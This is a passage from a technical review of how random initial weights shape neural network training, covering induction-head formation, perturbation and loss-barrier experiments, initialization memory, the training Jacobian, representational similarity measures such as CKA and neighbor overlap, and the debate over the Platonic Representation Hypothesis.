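Model size had no significant effect. Predicted and observed timing correlated at 0.98 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. The formula doesn't include the initial weights, so they can't matter much for the timing, at least at this scale.

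Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes constant. This affected how strongly induction heads formed, but not when they formed. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs, induction heads did not form.

Another experiment used text generated from the word-pair statistics of real text and varied two properties: how often a token recurred in the same sequence, and how often the recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When the following token was the same only 10% of the time, no model developed induction heads, however often tokens recurred. When tokens recurred only 10% of the time but the following token was the same more often, induction heads always formed. This makes sense because an induction head is useful only if what followed a token last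 time is a good guide to what comes next.

Repetition alone was not enough. In fully artificial data where each token was independent of the one before, induction heads did not form by this measure even when both figures were 90%. Near the minimum level of repetition, they formed only if the tokens also fell into categories and had the uneven frequencies of natural language, in which a few words are very common and many are rare.

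Singh and colleagues examined why the data can delay the formation of induction heads. They divided the mechanism into three parts: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching it to the current token, and copying the answer to the output. Each part is of little use until the others are trained, which would explain why the loss stays flat and then drops suddenly. They tested this by holding some parts at their correct values throughout training. Matching and copying the answer each improved much more smoothly when the other parts already worked. Adding characters to the data slowed the matching, while adding labels slowed the copying of the answer.

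### Heads that change function

Some heads become induction heads and later do something else. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, for example, their output is a list of numbers representing "give the opposite". Adding those numbers to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model give opposites even if that prompt contains no useful examples.

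In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, usually in slightly later layers. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. So even if researchers could predict from the initial weights which heads would be induction heads at step 1,000, they would not know what those heads would do in the finished model.

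Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that helps a head learn a more complex one. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Function-vector heads may instead continue to perform induction along with other functions, which would make their attention more varied and lower their induction scores. However, removing function-vector heads with little induction behavior greatly reduced the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is hard to explain if the function-vector mechanism depends on induction. A better test of the stepping-stone idea would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

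Wang and colleagues found similar changes in their two-layer transformer. The heads that became previous-token, current-token and induction heads had earlier helped to predict common short phrases, at around step 8,500. Another head in the first layer initially attended to spaces and later became one of the heads that predict phrases.

A task can also pass from one set of heads to another. In Singh and colleagues' network, first-layer heads contributed directly to the answer early in training. By the end, second-layer induction heads had taken over, and removing the first layer's direct contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The first-layer heads were still necessary, but now to supply the induction heads with information about previous tokens.

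## How training amplifies or erases differences in the initial weights

Small differences in the initial weights may decide which of eight heads becomes the strongest induction head. Training can amplify or shrink such differences, and it leaves some almost unchanged. Whether anyone could predict an outcome like this from the initial weights depends on which of these happens.

### Changing a single weight

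Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues measured this growth directly in *The Butterfly Effect*, by training pairs of networks that differed in one small, deliberate change:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it, and add a small change to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same random alterations of the images and the same rounding.
4. Compare the results.

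Without the change in step 2, the two networks came out identical, so any difference at the end must come from that change. Frankle and others ran similar experiments earlier, but their two copies received different batches after the split, which kept adding new differences.

The main comparison was the loss barrier. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the two trained networks and $\ell$ is the training loss, the barrier is

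$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of a network that blends the weights of the two networks. The other terms subtract the same blend of their losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the worst blend, at the halfway point, has a loss of 1.63, the barrier is 1.5. A barrier close to zero is called linear mode connectivity, which means that every network on the straight line between the two works about as well as they do, so one can average their weights. A high barrier means that the two networks lie in separate low-loss regions, or basins.

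For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, even though this change was smaller than the rounding differences between ordinary runs on a graphics processor. By about step 125 of 25,000, the smallest changes had much less effect. Halfway through training, only changes of around 10% of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. This fits the evidence from rewinding, where a few hundred steps of training determined whether a good ticket could be found.

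The direction of a change made at the start of training hardly mattered. A random change and a change in the direction of one extra gradient step both produced a high barrier. A wider, shallower network with a longer warmup was more stable, but the barrier at the start never disappeared. Training with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's updates separately, was less stable than with plain gradient descent. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether larger batches and weight decay help.

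The two copies had probably learned different functions, rather than the same function with their units in a different order. A difference in order alone could create a barrier, because blending the networks would mix unrelated units. To test for this permutation symmetry, Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not shrink. The same method does reduce barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights, though a better matching method might do more.

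The reordering also showed how many units matched the unit in the same position in the other network. In the ResNets, pairs of networks with higher barriers tended to have fewer of these matches, but the correlation was weak, and the experiment did not identify what any unit computed.

### Pretrained networks and language models

Networks are far more stable when they start from pretrained weights. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. When pretraining had run long enough, changing the starting weights by up to 1% of their size produced no measurable barrier between the two fine-tuned copies. The copies still moved apart, by about the same distance whether the change was 0.001% or 1%, but they stayed in the same basin.

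More pretraining did not always help, however. After fine-tuning on two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. OLMo, an open language model with a billion weights, showed a similar pattern on math problems. The researchers speculate that long pretraining overfits a model to its original data and makes it brittle.

These were fine-tuning experiments. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested similar changes during the pretraining of a language model with 77 million weights. At step 2,000 of 5,000, the researchers changed the weights by about $10^{-5}$ in one copy of the model, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same text. After 200 more steps, the copies disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7% of the time and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, although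 their loss was almost the same. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, they gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions, but both had an accuracy of 56.0%.

Models with similar loss can disagree so often because, in many predictions, the top tokens are almost equally likely. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 31% and 30%, a slight shift reverses their order but barely affects the average loss. When a model generates text, one such reversal changes everything that follows, and only 0.8% of the generated passages remained identical.

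The same change at step 4,000 had little effect. A thousand steps later, the copies disagreed on 1% to 1.5% of tokens, compared with about 27% after the change at step 2,000. In runs with two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. So language models can still be sensitive after the first few hundred steps. Much of the variation may follow the learning rate, which correlated at 0.98 with how far apart the copies' updates ended up. The effect was much smaller in a pretrained OLMo model with about 1.5 billion weights, where the copies disagreed on about 2.3% of tokens.

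Bo Liu and colleagues found that changing the optimizer's running averages had about as much effect as changing the weights. This may explain why the leftover gradient in Pythia's weight-seed models was enough to make them diverge far from the original.

### When training forgets the initial scale

In other experiments, differences in the initial weights had almost no effect on the result. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is a standard choice. They trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 25 scales, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds for each combination. They define initialization memory as

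$$\max_{\sigma_w} A(\sigma_w) - \min_{\sigma_w} A(\sigma_w),$$

where $A(\sigma_w)$ is the average test accuracy over the seeds. If the scale makes no difference to accuracy, the memory is zero.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate of 0.001, the memory was 26.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks classified more than 99.5% of their training images correctly at every scale. Fitting the training data therefore didn't erase the influence of the starting point. With Adam under the same conditions, the memory was only 4.3 points. Larger initial weights also led to larger final weights with SGD, while Adam brought the weights towards a common size.

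SGD can also erase the effect of the initial weights' scale. Das and colleagues used a well-tuned standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next), weight decay and random alterations of the images. At a batch size of 128, the networks reached 94.2% accuracy from both the smallest and the largest initial scale.

Batch normalization rescales the incoming sums of most units in these networks to a standard size, so multiplying the weights by 25 barely changes the output, but it makes each SGD update much smaller relative to the weights. Networks with large initial weights may therefore have trained as if their learning rate were much lower, and SGD did take far longer to fit the training images in those networks. The gap in accuracy could come mostly from this slower learning, and it needn't mean that the random weights contained anything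 useful.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes through the data is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three clocks instead, one for each process that erases the initial scale. If $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $b$ the batch size and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, the clocks are

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adaptive}} = \sum_k \eta_k.$$

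A network with just two weights, $a$ and $b'$, shows where these come from. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b'$, so only the product $ab'$ affects its output. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. A gradient step changes $a$ to $a - \eta g b'$ and $b'$ to $b' - \eta g a$. Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}'^{\,2} = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\,(a^2 - b'^2).$$

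With very small steps, $\eta^2$ is negligible and the difference $a^2 - b'^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. Suppose the correct product is 1. Weights that start at 2 and 2 end at 1 and 1, while weights that start at 4 and 1 end at about 3.88 and 0.26. The two networks give the same outputs as each other both before and after training, but the second network's weights remain very unequal.

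Larger steps shrink the difference by a fraction $\eta^2 g^2$ each time. Near the end of training, $g$ averages about zero but still varies between batches, and it varies less when batches are large. This is why the first clock contains the factor $\eta^2/b$. Weight decay works faster because it shrinks both weights at every step, whatever the gradient is. It multiplies the difference by $e^{-2T_{\text{decay}}}$. Adam scales the two gradients separately, so terms that cancel under SGD no longer do, and each step can change the difference by an amount proportional to $\eta$.

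At a learning rate of 0.001, $\eta^2$ is one millionth, so the first clock barely moves. The table compares this clock with the memory that Das and colleagues measured for SGD without momentum or weight decay. The clock values are calculated with a constant learning rate, although most runs lowered it gradually.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes through the data | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Memory (points) |
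|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The memory falls sharply only once the clock passes about 1, which is why 5,000 passes hardly helped. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, bringing the clock to 4.7 would take about 1.9 million passes. Adam's clock reaches about 94 in 300 passes.

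Weight decay has a similar threshold. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 brought the second clock to 0.94, and the memory was still 17.4 points. Increasing the weight decay to 0.005 brought the clock to 4.7, and the memory fell to 0.9 points.

The long runs and several of the others used only one seed. Das and colleagues proved their results about the clocks for simple linear networks and treat them as a guide to how ResNets behave. They tested only the overall scale of the initial weights, and only on CIFAR-10, so the thresholds may differ for language models.

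### Equal accuracy, different solutions

Training can erase a 25-fold difference in scale and also magnify a tiny change to one weight. These findings are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. Initialization memory compares average accuracies, and averaging over ten seeds removes whatever is peculiar to each set of random weights, so the memory can be zero even if every seed leads to a different network. In the butterfly experiments, the trained networks all had test accuracies of about 88% to 90%, however high the barriers between them.

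Adam made accuracy nearly independent of the initial scale, but it also made training more sensitive to small changes. A training method can reliably find a good solution even when the exact initial weights determine which one it finds. These solutions are equally accurate but can disagree on individual examples, as the language models' changed answers show.

The initial weights may also leave a recognizable trace. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. With another random seed, a different token was the most frequent top prediction, at 6.35%. This happens because the random layers push the activations for different sequences towards a common direction, which depends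 on the initial weights. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-2 model, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of the sequences.

Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through training. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them to identify the seed a language model started from. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data could be told apart by the text they write, sometimes even when only the random seed differed. But we can't tell from a lasting preference for certain tokens where an induction head will form.

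### Directions that training leaves unchanged

Training does not treat all changes to the initial weights alike. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, examined every possible direction of change in a small digit classifier with 4,810 weights. If $\theta_0$ is the list of initial weights and $\theta_T$ the list of trained weights, the training Jacobian is the table of derivatives

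$$J = \frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_0}.$$

For a small change $\delta$ to the initial weights, the trained weights change by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the trained weights with respect to the initial weights. The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives a set of perpendicular directions in the space of initial weights and a stretching factor for each. If the factor is 10, training enlarges a small difference in that direction tenfold, and if it is 0.1, training shrinks the difference by 90%.

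Training clearly amplified changes to the initial weights along about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, and shrank them along about 750. Along around 3,000 directions, nearly two thirds of the total, changes appeared in the trained weights with almost exactly the same size and direction. This held even for changes far larger than a linear approximation can normally handle.

These unchanged directions had almost no effect on the classifier's answers for ordinary test digits, but they mattered about as much as the other directions on images with inverted colors or pure noise. This can happen when a pixel is black in every training image. Its value is always zero, so the weights attached to it never receive a gradient and keep their random initial values. They affect the output only when that pixel is not black, as when the colors are inverted. Such pixels probably account for only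 part of the 3,000 directions, but the rest seem to follow the same principle.

The set of unchanged directions was similar across random seeds and when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the labels, but the set almost disappeared when they trained on noise images. So the architecture and the input data largely determine which directions training leaves unchanged, and the seed determines the values that persist along them. Training restricted to these directions made almost no progress, while training restricted to the rest worked about as well as usual.

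Besides amplifying or erasing initial differences, training can leave much of the random starting point in place without it contributing to what the network does on familiar inputs. These remnants could also preserve traces of the particular seed, although nobody appears to have tested this. Weight decay should shrink them, because the training data produces no gradient to counteract it.

The evidence comes from very small networks. For a classifier with 61,706 weights, most factors were again close to one, but computing them took hundreds of processor-days, and Belrose and Scherlis could not compute the directions in time. The Jacobian also describes only small changes around one starting point, and the approximation soon became inaccurate along the most strongly amplified direction.

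### Why a determined outcome can be hard to predict

Even with the batches and the rounding fixed, predicting a trained network without running the training would require a shortcut, such as a simplified model of how the weights change. Any shortcut introduces small errors, and an error near the start acts like the deliberate changes in the butterfly experiments. If changing one weight by less than a rounding error leads to a different basin, a simplified model will probably predict the wrong basin.

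Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between two copies of a network nor the loss barrier between them grew exponentially over training, unlike small errors in weather forecasts. The usual formulas for how far ahead one can forecast assume exponential growth, so they don't apply directly, but predicting the result of training from the initial weights is still difficult in practice.

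Two networks with a high barrier between them can still be alike in some ways. In modular addition, a tiny change to the weights should alter which of a neuron's frequency components comes to dominate only if the leading components start out nearly tied. Two networks could therefore share most of their neurons' frequencies and still have a barrier between them because of the neurons that differ. The butterfly experiments compared whole networks, so they don't show how many individual functions would have stayed in place.

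Prediction could also be easier from weights taken shortly after training begins. ResNet-20 lost much of its sensitivity within the first 0.5% of training, so differences in the weights at that point would be amplified far less than differences in the initial weights. Ding and colleagues' classifier for modular addition already did something similar by including each circle's early growth. Forecasts for language models might have to be made later, because the most sensitive checkpoints in Bo Liu and colleagues' small model came between 30% and 70% of the way through training.

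## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representations

Two networks can lie in separate basins and still have learned many of the same features. Comparing their weights directly won't show this, because units that detect the same feature can be in different positions in each network. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and compare the activations. The activations that an input produces in one layer are the network's representation of that input.

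### Matching units, alone and in groups

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different random initial weights. All four used the same slight variation on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers measured how strongly each unit's activations correlated with those of units in the same layer of another network, using a large set of held-out images. They then searched for the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total correlation.

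Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, and others had nothing close. The share without a good counterpart was much higher in the later layers:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no match above 0.5 correlation | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

A unit without a counterpart may still have learned something the other network learned too. Suppose one network uses six units to represent the variety of human faces and the other uses five. One of the six has no counterpart, although the two groups contain the same information. To test for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many of them. About five units were enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and two or three in the second. They concluded that small groups of units represent the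 same information in both networks but divide it up differently. In the other three layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, applied a stricter test. Two groups of units, one from each network, match if every unit in either group can be closely reproduced by a weighted sum of the units in the other. This criterion makes sense because the next layer uses only weighted sums of its inputs, so matching groups give it the same information. The algorithm starts with all the units of a layer in both networks and repeatedly removes those that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce. In most convolutional layers, almost nothing was left. More units matched near the input and the output, where the networks receive the same images and are trained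 to give the same answers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of a unit's variation unexplained, so the first study counted fairly loose resemblances as matches. The second discarded any unit that the other network reproduced only roughly. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different things or the test was the wrong one.

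Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used a graded score of similarity. Canonical correlation analysis takes a weighted sum of the units in each network, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score averages these correlations, giving more weight to sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

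By this measure, wider networks ended up more alike than narrow ones. Morcos and colleagues had expected this from the lottery ticket hypothesis, since wide networks are more likely to contain the same good subnetworks. But the result also fits theories of very wide networks in which the effects of individual random weights average out. In later layers, networks trained on correct labels also resembled each other more than networks that had memorized random labels did, while in early layers the two groups were equally consistent.

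They also trained 200 networks of one architecture with different learning rates and initial weights, and the networks' eighth layers fell into five distinct clusters. An earlier test of how well the networks tolerated losing units had produced almost the same five groups, so the clusters are probably not an artifact of the measure. Because the learning rate varied along with the initial weights, this experiment can't show whether a different seed alone would move a network to another cluster.

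### Global similarity and shared neighbors

More recent studies mostly compare how each network arranges a set of inputs, such as whether its representation of a cat is closer to that of a dog or a truck, instead of matching units between networks. Researchers call this arrangement the geometry of the representation, and reordering the units doesn't change it.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the whole arrangement at once. For each network, one first subtracts the average activation and then makes a table $K$ whose entry $K(i,j)$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. The score measures how well the two tables agree:

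$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)\,K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_B(i,j)^2}}.$$

Neighbor overlap considers only which inputs are close together. For each of $m$ inputs, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbors in each network, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

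Both scores are 1 for identical arrangements, but they can differ greatly. Suppose two networks each represent a picture by a single number:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Truck | 11 | 21 |
| Apple | 20 | 10 |
| Pear | 21 | 11 |

In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbor is the dog, the car's is the truck, and the apple's is the pear, so the overlap with $k=1$ is 1, the maximum. But the cat is 10 away from the car in network A and 20 away in network B, and CKA is only 0.25. The overlap also depends on $k$. It falls to 0.5 with $k=2$, because every picture's second-nearest neighbor differs between the networks.

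### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. For their main evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model was, the more closely the arrangement of its caption representations matched the arrangement of the vision models' picture representations.

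In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size had distorted some of these scores in two ways. First, CKA gives even unrelated networks a positive score when their layers are wide and the inputs are few, and this chance score grows roughly in proportion to the width. Second, the original study compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. A deeper model has more layers to compare, which raises its highest score by chance alone.

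Their correction randomly re-pairs the pictures and captions many times and finds the highest score over all layers each time. The level that these random scores exceed only 5% of the time, $\tau$, becomes the new zero, and the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement is a much smaller problem for neighbor overlap, because two random lists of 10 neighbors out of 1,023 share only about 1% of their entries, however wide the layers are.

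Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between neighbors or the global arrangement of inputs. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

### Replies to the recalibration

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global score that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two models had in common rose with model capability, even after the correction.

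They then reduced the credit for each shared link when the two models disagreed on its length. With a 10% mismatch cutting the credit by about 60%, the neighbor score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. This suggests that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

However, the tree score may be less global than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbor overlap for $k=1$.

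Shi and colleagues also argued that the correction could have removed the trend in CKA. The chance score differs between layers, and $\tau$ tends to reflect the layer pair with the highest chance score, even if the observed maximum comes from another pair. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with $\tau = 0.10$, and a larger one scores 0.35 with $\tau = 0.20$. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the small model now ranks higher, even though the larger model's $\tau$ may come from a layer pair that did not produce its score of 0.35.

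They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between model size and CKA with the vision models, using the highest score over all layers:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than $\tau$. When the researchers compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

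That seems right, although their own evidence is limited. Two of the model families had only three sizes each, and preparing the activations differently could reverse the trends in BLOOMZ's middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. So even the neighbor-overlap trend, which everyone had accepted, depends on choices in the analysis.

Another critique, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that neighbor overlap falls sharply as the set of inputs grows. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the finer scale of the comparison, since with more images the ten nearest neighbors are closer and more alike, and models have to agree on finer distinctions. As the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The fitted trends imply a fall of about 58% between pairs of vision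 models, but only about 4% between Pythia models that differed in their seed. Networks that share an architecture and training data thus seem to agree on much finer distinctions than networks that share neither.

### Geometry before and after training

Some of this agreement could already exist before training. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, October 2026) measured neighbor overlap in 20 vision models and 17 language models before training, with three sets of random weights for each. It used ten neighbors per input and the best-matching layers of each pair of models, so other layers would overlap less.

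| Networks compared | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different seeds, both untrained | 0.83 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Different families, both untrained | 0.54 | about 0.35 |
| Trained and untrained | 0.19 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The vision figures are averages. Two untrained copies of a vision model agree on most neighbors, even though their weights have nothing in common. A single layer of $N$ random units shows how this is possible. The similarity of its representations of two inputs $x$ and $y$ is

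$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(w_i\cdot x)\,g(w_i\cdot y),$$

where $w_i$ holds the random weights of unit $i$ and $g$ is the rule it applies. This is an average over many random draws, so in a wide layer it comes out nearly the same for every seed. The architecture and the inputs determine the geometry almost completely, while the individual units remain arbitrary.

Training then replaces most of this geometry. A trained vision model and a random network share only about two of an image's ten nearest neighbors (an overlap of 0.19). The high agreement between seeds before training therefore doesn't explain why trained networks agree.

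Pairs of model families whose geometry overlapped more before training also overlapped more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69 for vision and 0.91 for language. Gröger and colleagues offer a theoretical reason: if training steadily shrinks the gap between two networks, pairs that start closer will reach the threshold for agreement sooner. But they assume this shrinking rather than derive it. The correlation may also have other causes, because models with similar architectures often have similar training data and objectives. The 21 vision comparisons apparently include each of the six families paired with itself, since six families form only 15 different pairs. Self-pairings would tend to score high both before and after training, which could raise the correlation.

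The geometry of untrained models barely predicted how well a small trained adapter could connect a vision model to a language model. Its correlation with success was 0.11, while a score based on the trained models' neighbors reached 0.91.

In one simple case, the initial weights permanently affect the geometry of the representation. A linear autoencoder multiplies its input by a matrix $E$ to get a representation, then multiplies that by a matrix $W$ to reconstruct the input. Doubling one number in the representation and halving the weights applied to it doesn't change the output, so the task doesn't determine how stretched the representation is. Shi and colleagues proved that the initial weights determine this when the training steps are very small, because $EE^\top - W^\top W$ then keeps its initial value, just as $a^2 - b'^2$ did in the network with two weights.

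Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of autoencoders met the researchers' standard for agreement at any dataset size, whether agreement was measured by neighbors, distances or centered kernel alignment (CKA). With weight decay, or with very small initial weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. Even without weight decay, though, all 96 pairs of image classifiers agreed on neighbors after training on 250,000 images, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

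### When language models' outputs converge

Networks with different seeds do not simply grow more alike as they train. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models, with five seeds at each of five sizes. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every token. The models went through four phases:

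1. **Until about step 16**, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they differed little.
2. **From step 16 to 256**, they quickly became more alike. They were learning how common each token is, which is the same for every seed.
3. **From step 256 to 2,000**, they quickly grew apart as they began to use the context.
4. **After step 2,000**, they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

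The models' loss fell throughout, including in the third phase, when their predictions diverged, so each model must have been improving in a somewhat different way. Trott saw previous-token heads form during the same period, in layers that varied with the seed. The fourth phase began at about the time induction heads appeared. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincided.

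By the end of training, models with different seeds had converged on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. This is probably because the data contains many examples of common words and few of rare ones, so the seed has more influence on how a model handles rare words.

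## Predicting representations from the statistics of the data

Language models trained from different seeds represent common words the most similarly. For a few families of common words, researchers can calculate from text statistics alone how a model will arrange them. The best-known example is the months, which trained language models place on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this circle from counts of how often words appear near each other.

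### From word counts to a circle

Two words co-occur when they appear close together in a text, in this study within 16 words. Let $P_i$ be the share of all words that are word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the share of nearby pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$. If words were scattered at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a table whose entries are

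$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

The entry is zero if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and negative if they do so less often.

Word2vec, an older and much simpler kind of language model, learns an embedding for each word from co-occurrence alone. Earlier work showed that training it roughly amounts to finding embeddings whose dot products match $M^\star$ as closely as possible. Linear algebra gives the solution without training. One finds the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, the lists $v$ for which $M^\star v = \lambda v$, and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda$. Word $i$ gets the coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i)$, $\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i)$ and so on.

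Suppose the entry for two months in the month table depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that the entry for January and February equals the entry for November and December. Each row is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, so every diagonal repeats a single value.

The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Multiplying a wave by the table replaces its value at each month with a weighted sum of its values at all months, with equal weights for the months $d$ steps before and after. Since $\cos(\theta-\delta)+\cos(\theta+\delta) = 2\cos\delta\cos\theta$, each such pair adds up to the same multiple of the original value at every month, so the multiplication only rescales the wave.

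Take four items on a cycle, such as the seasons, and suppose the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Eigenvector | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

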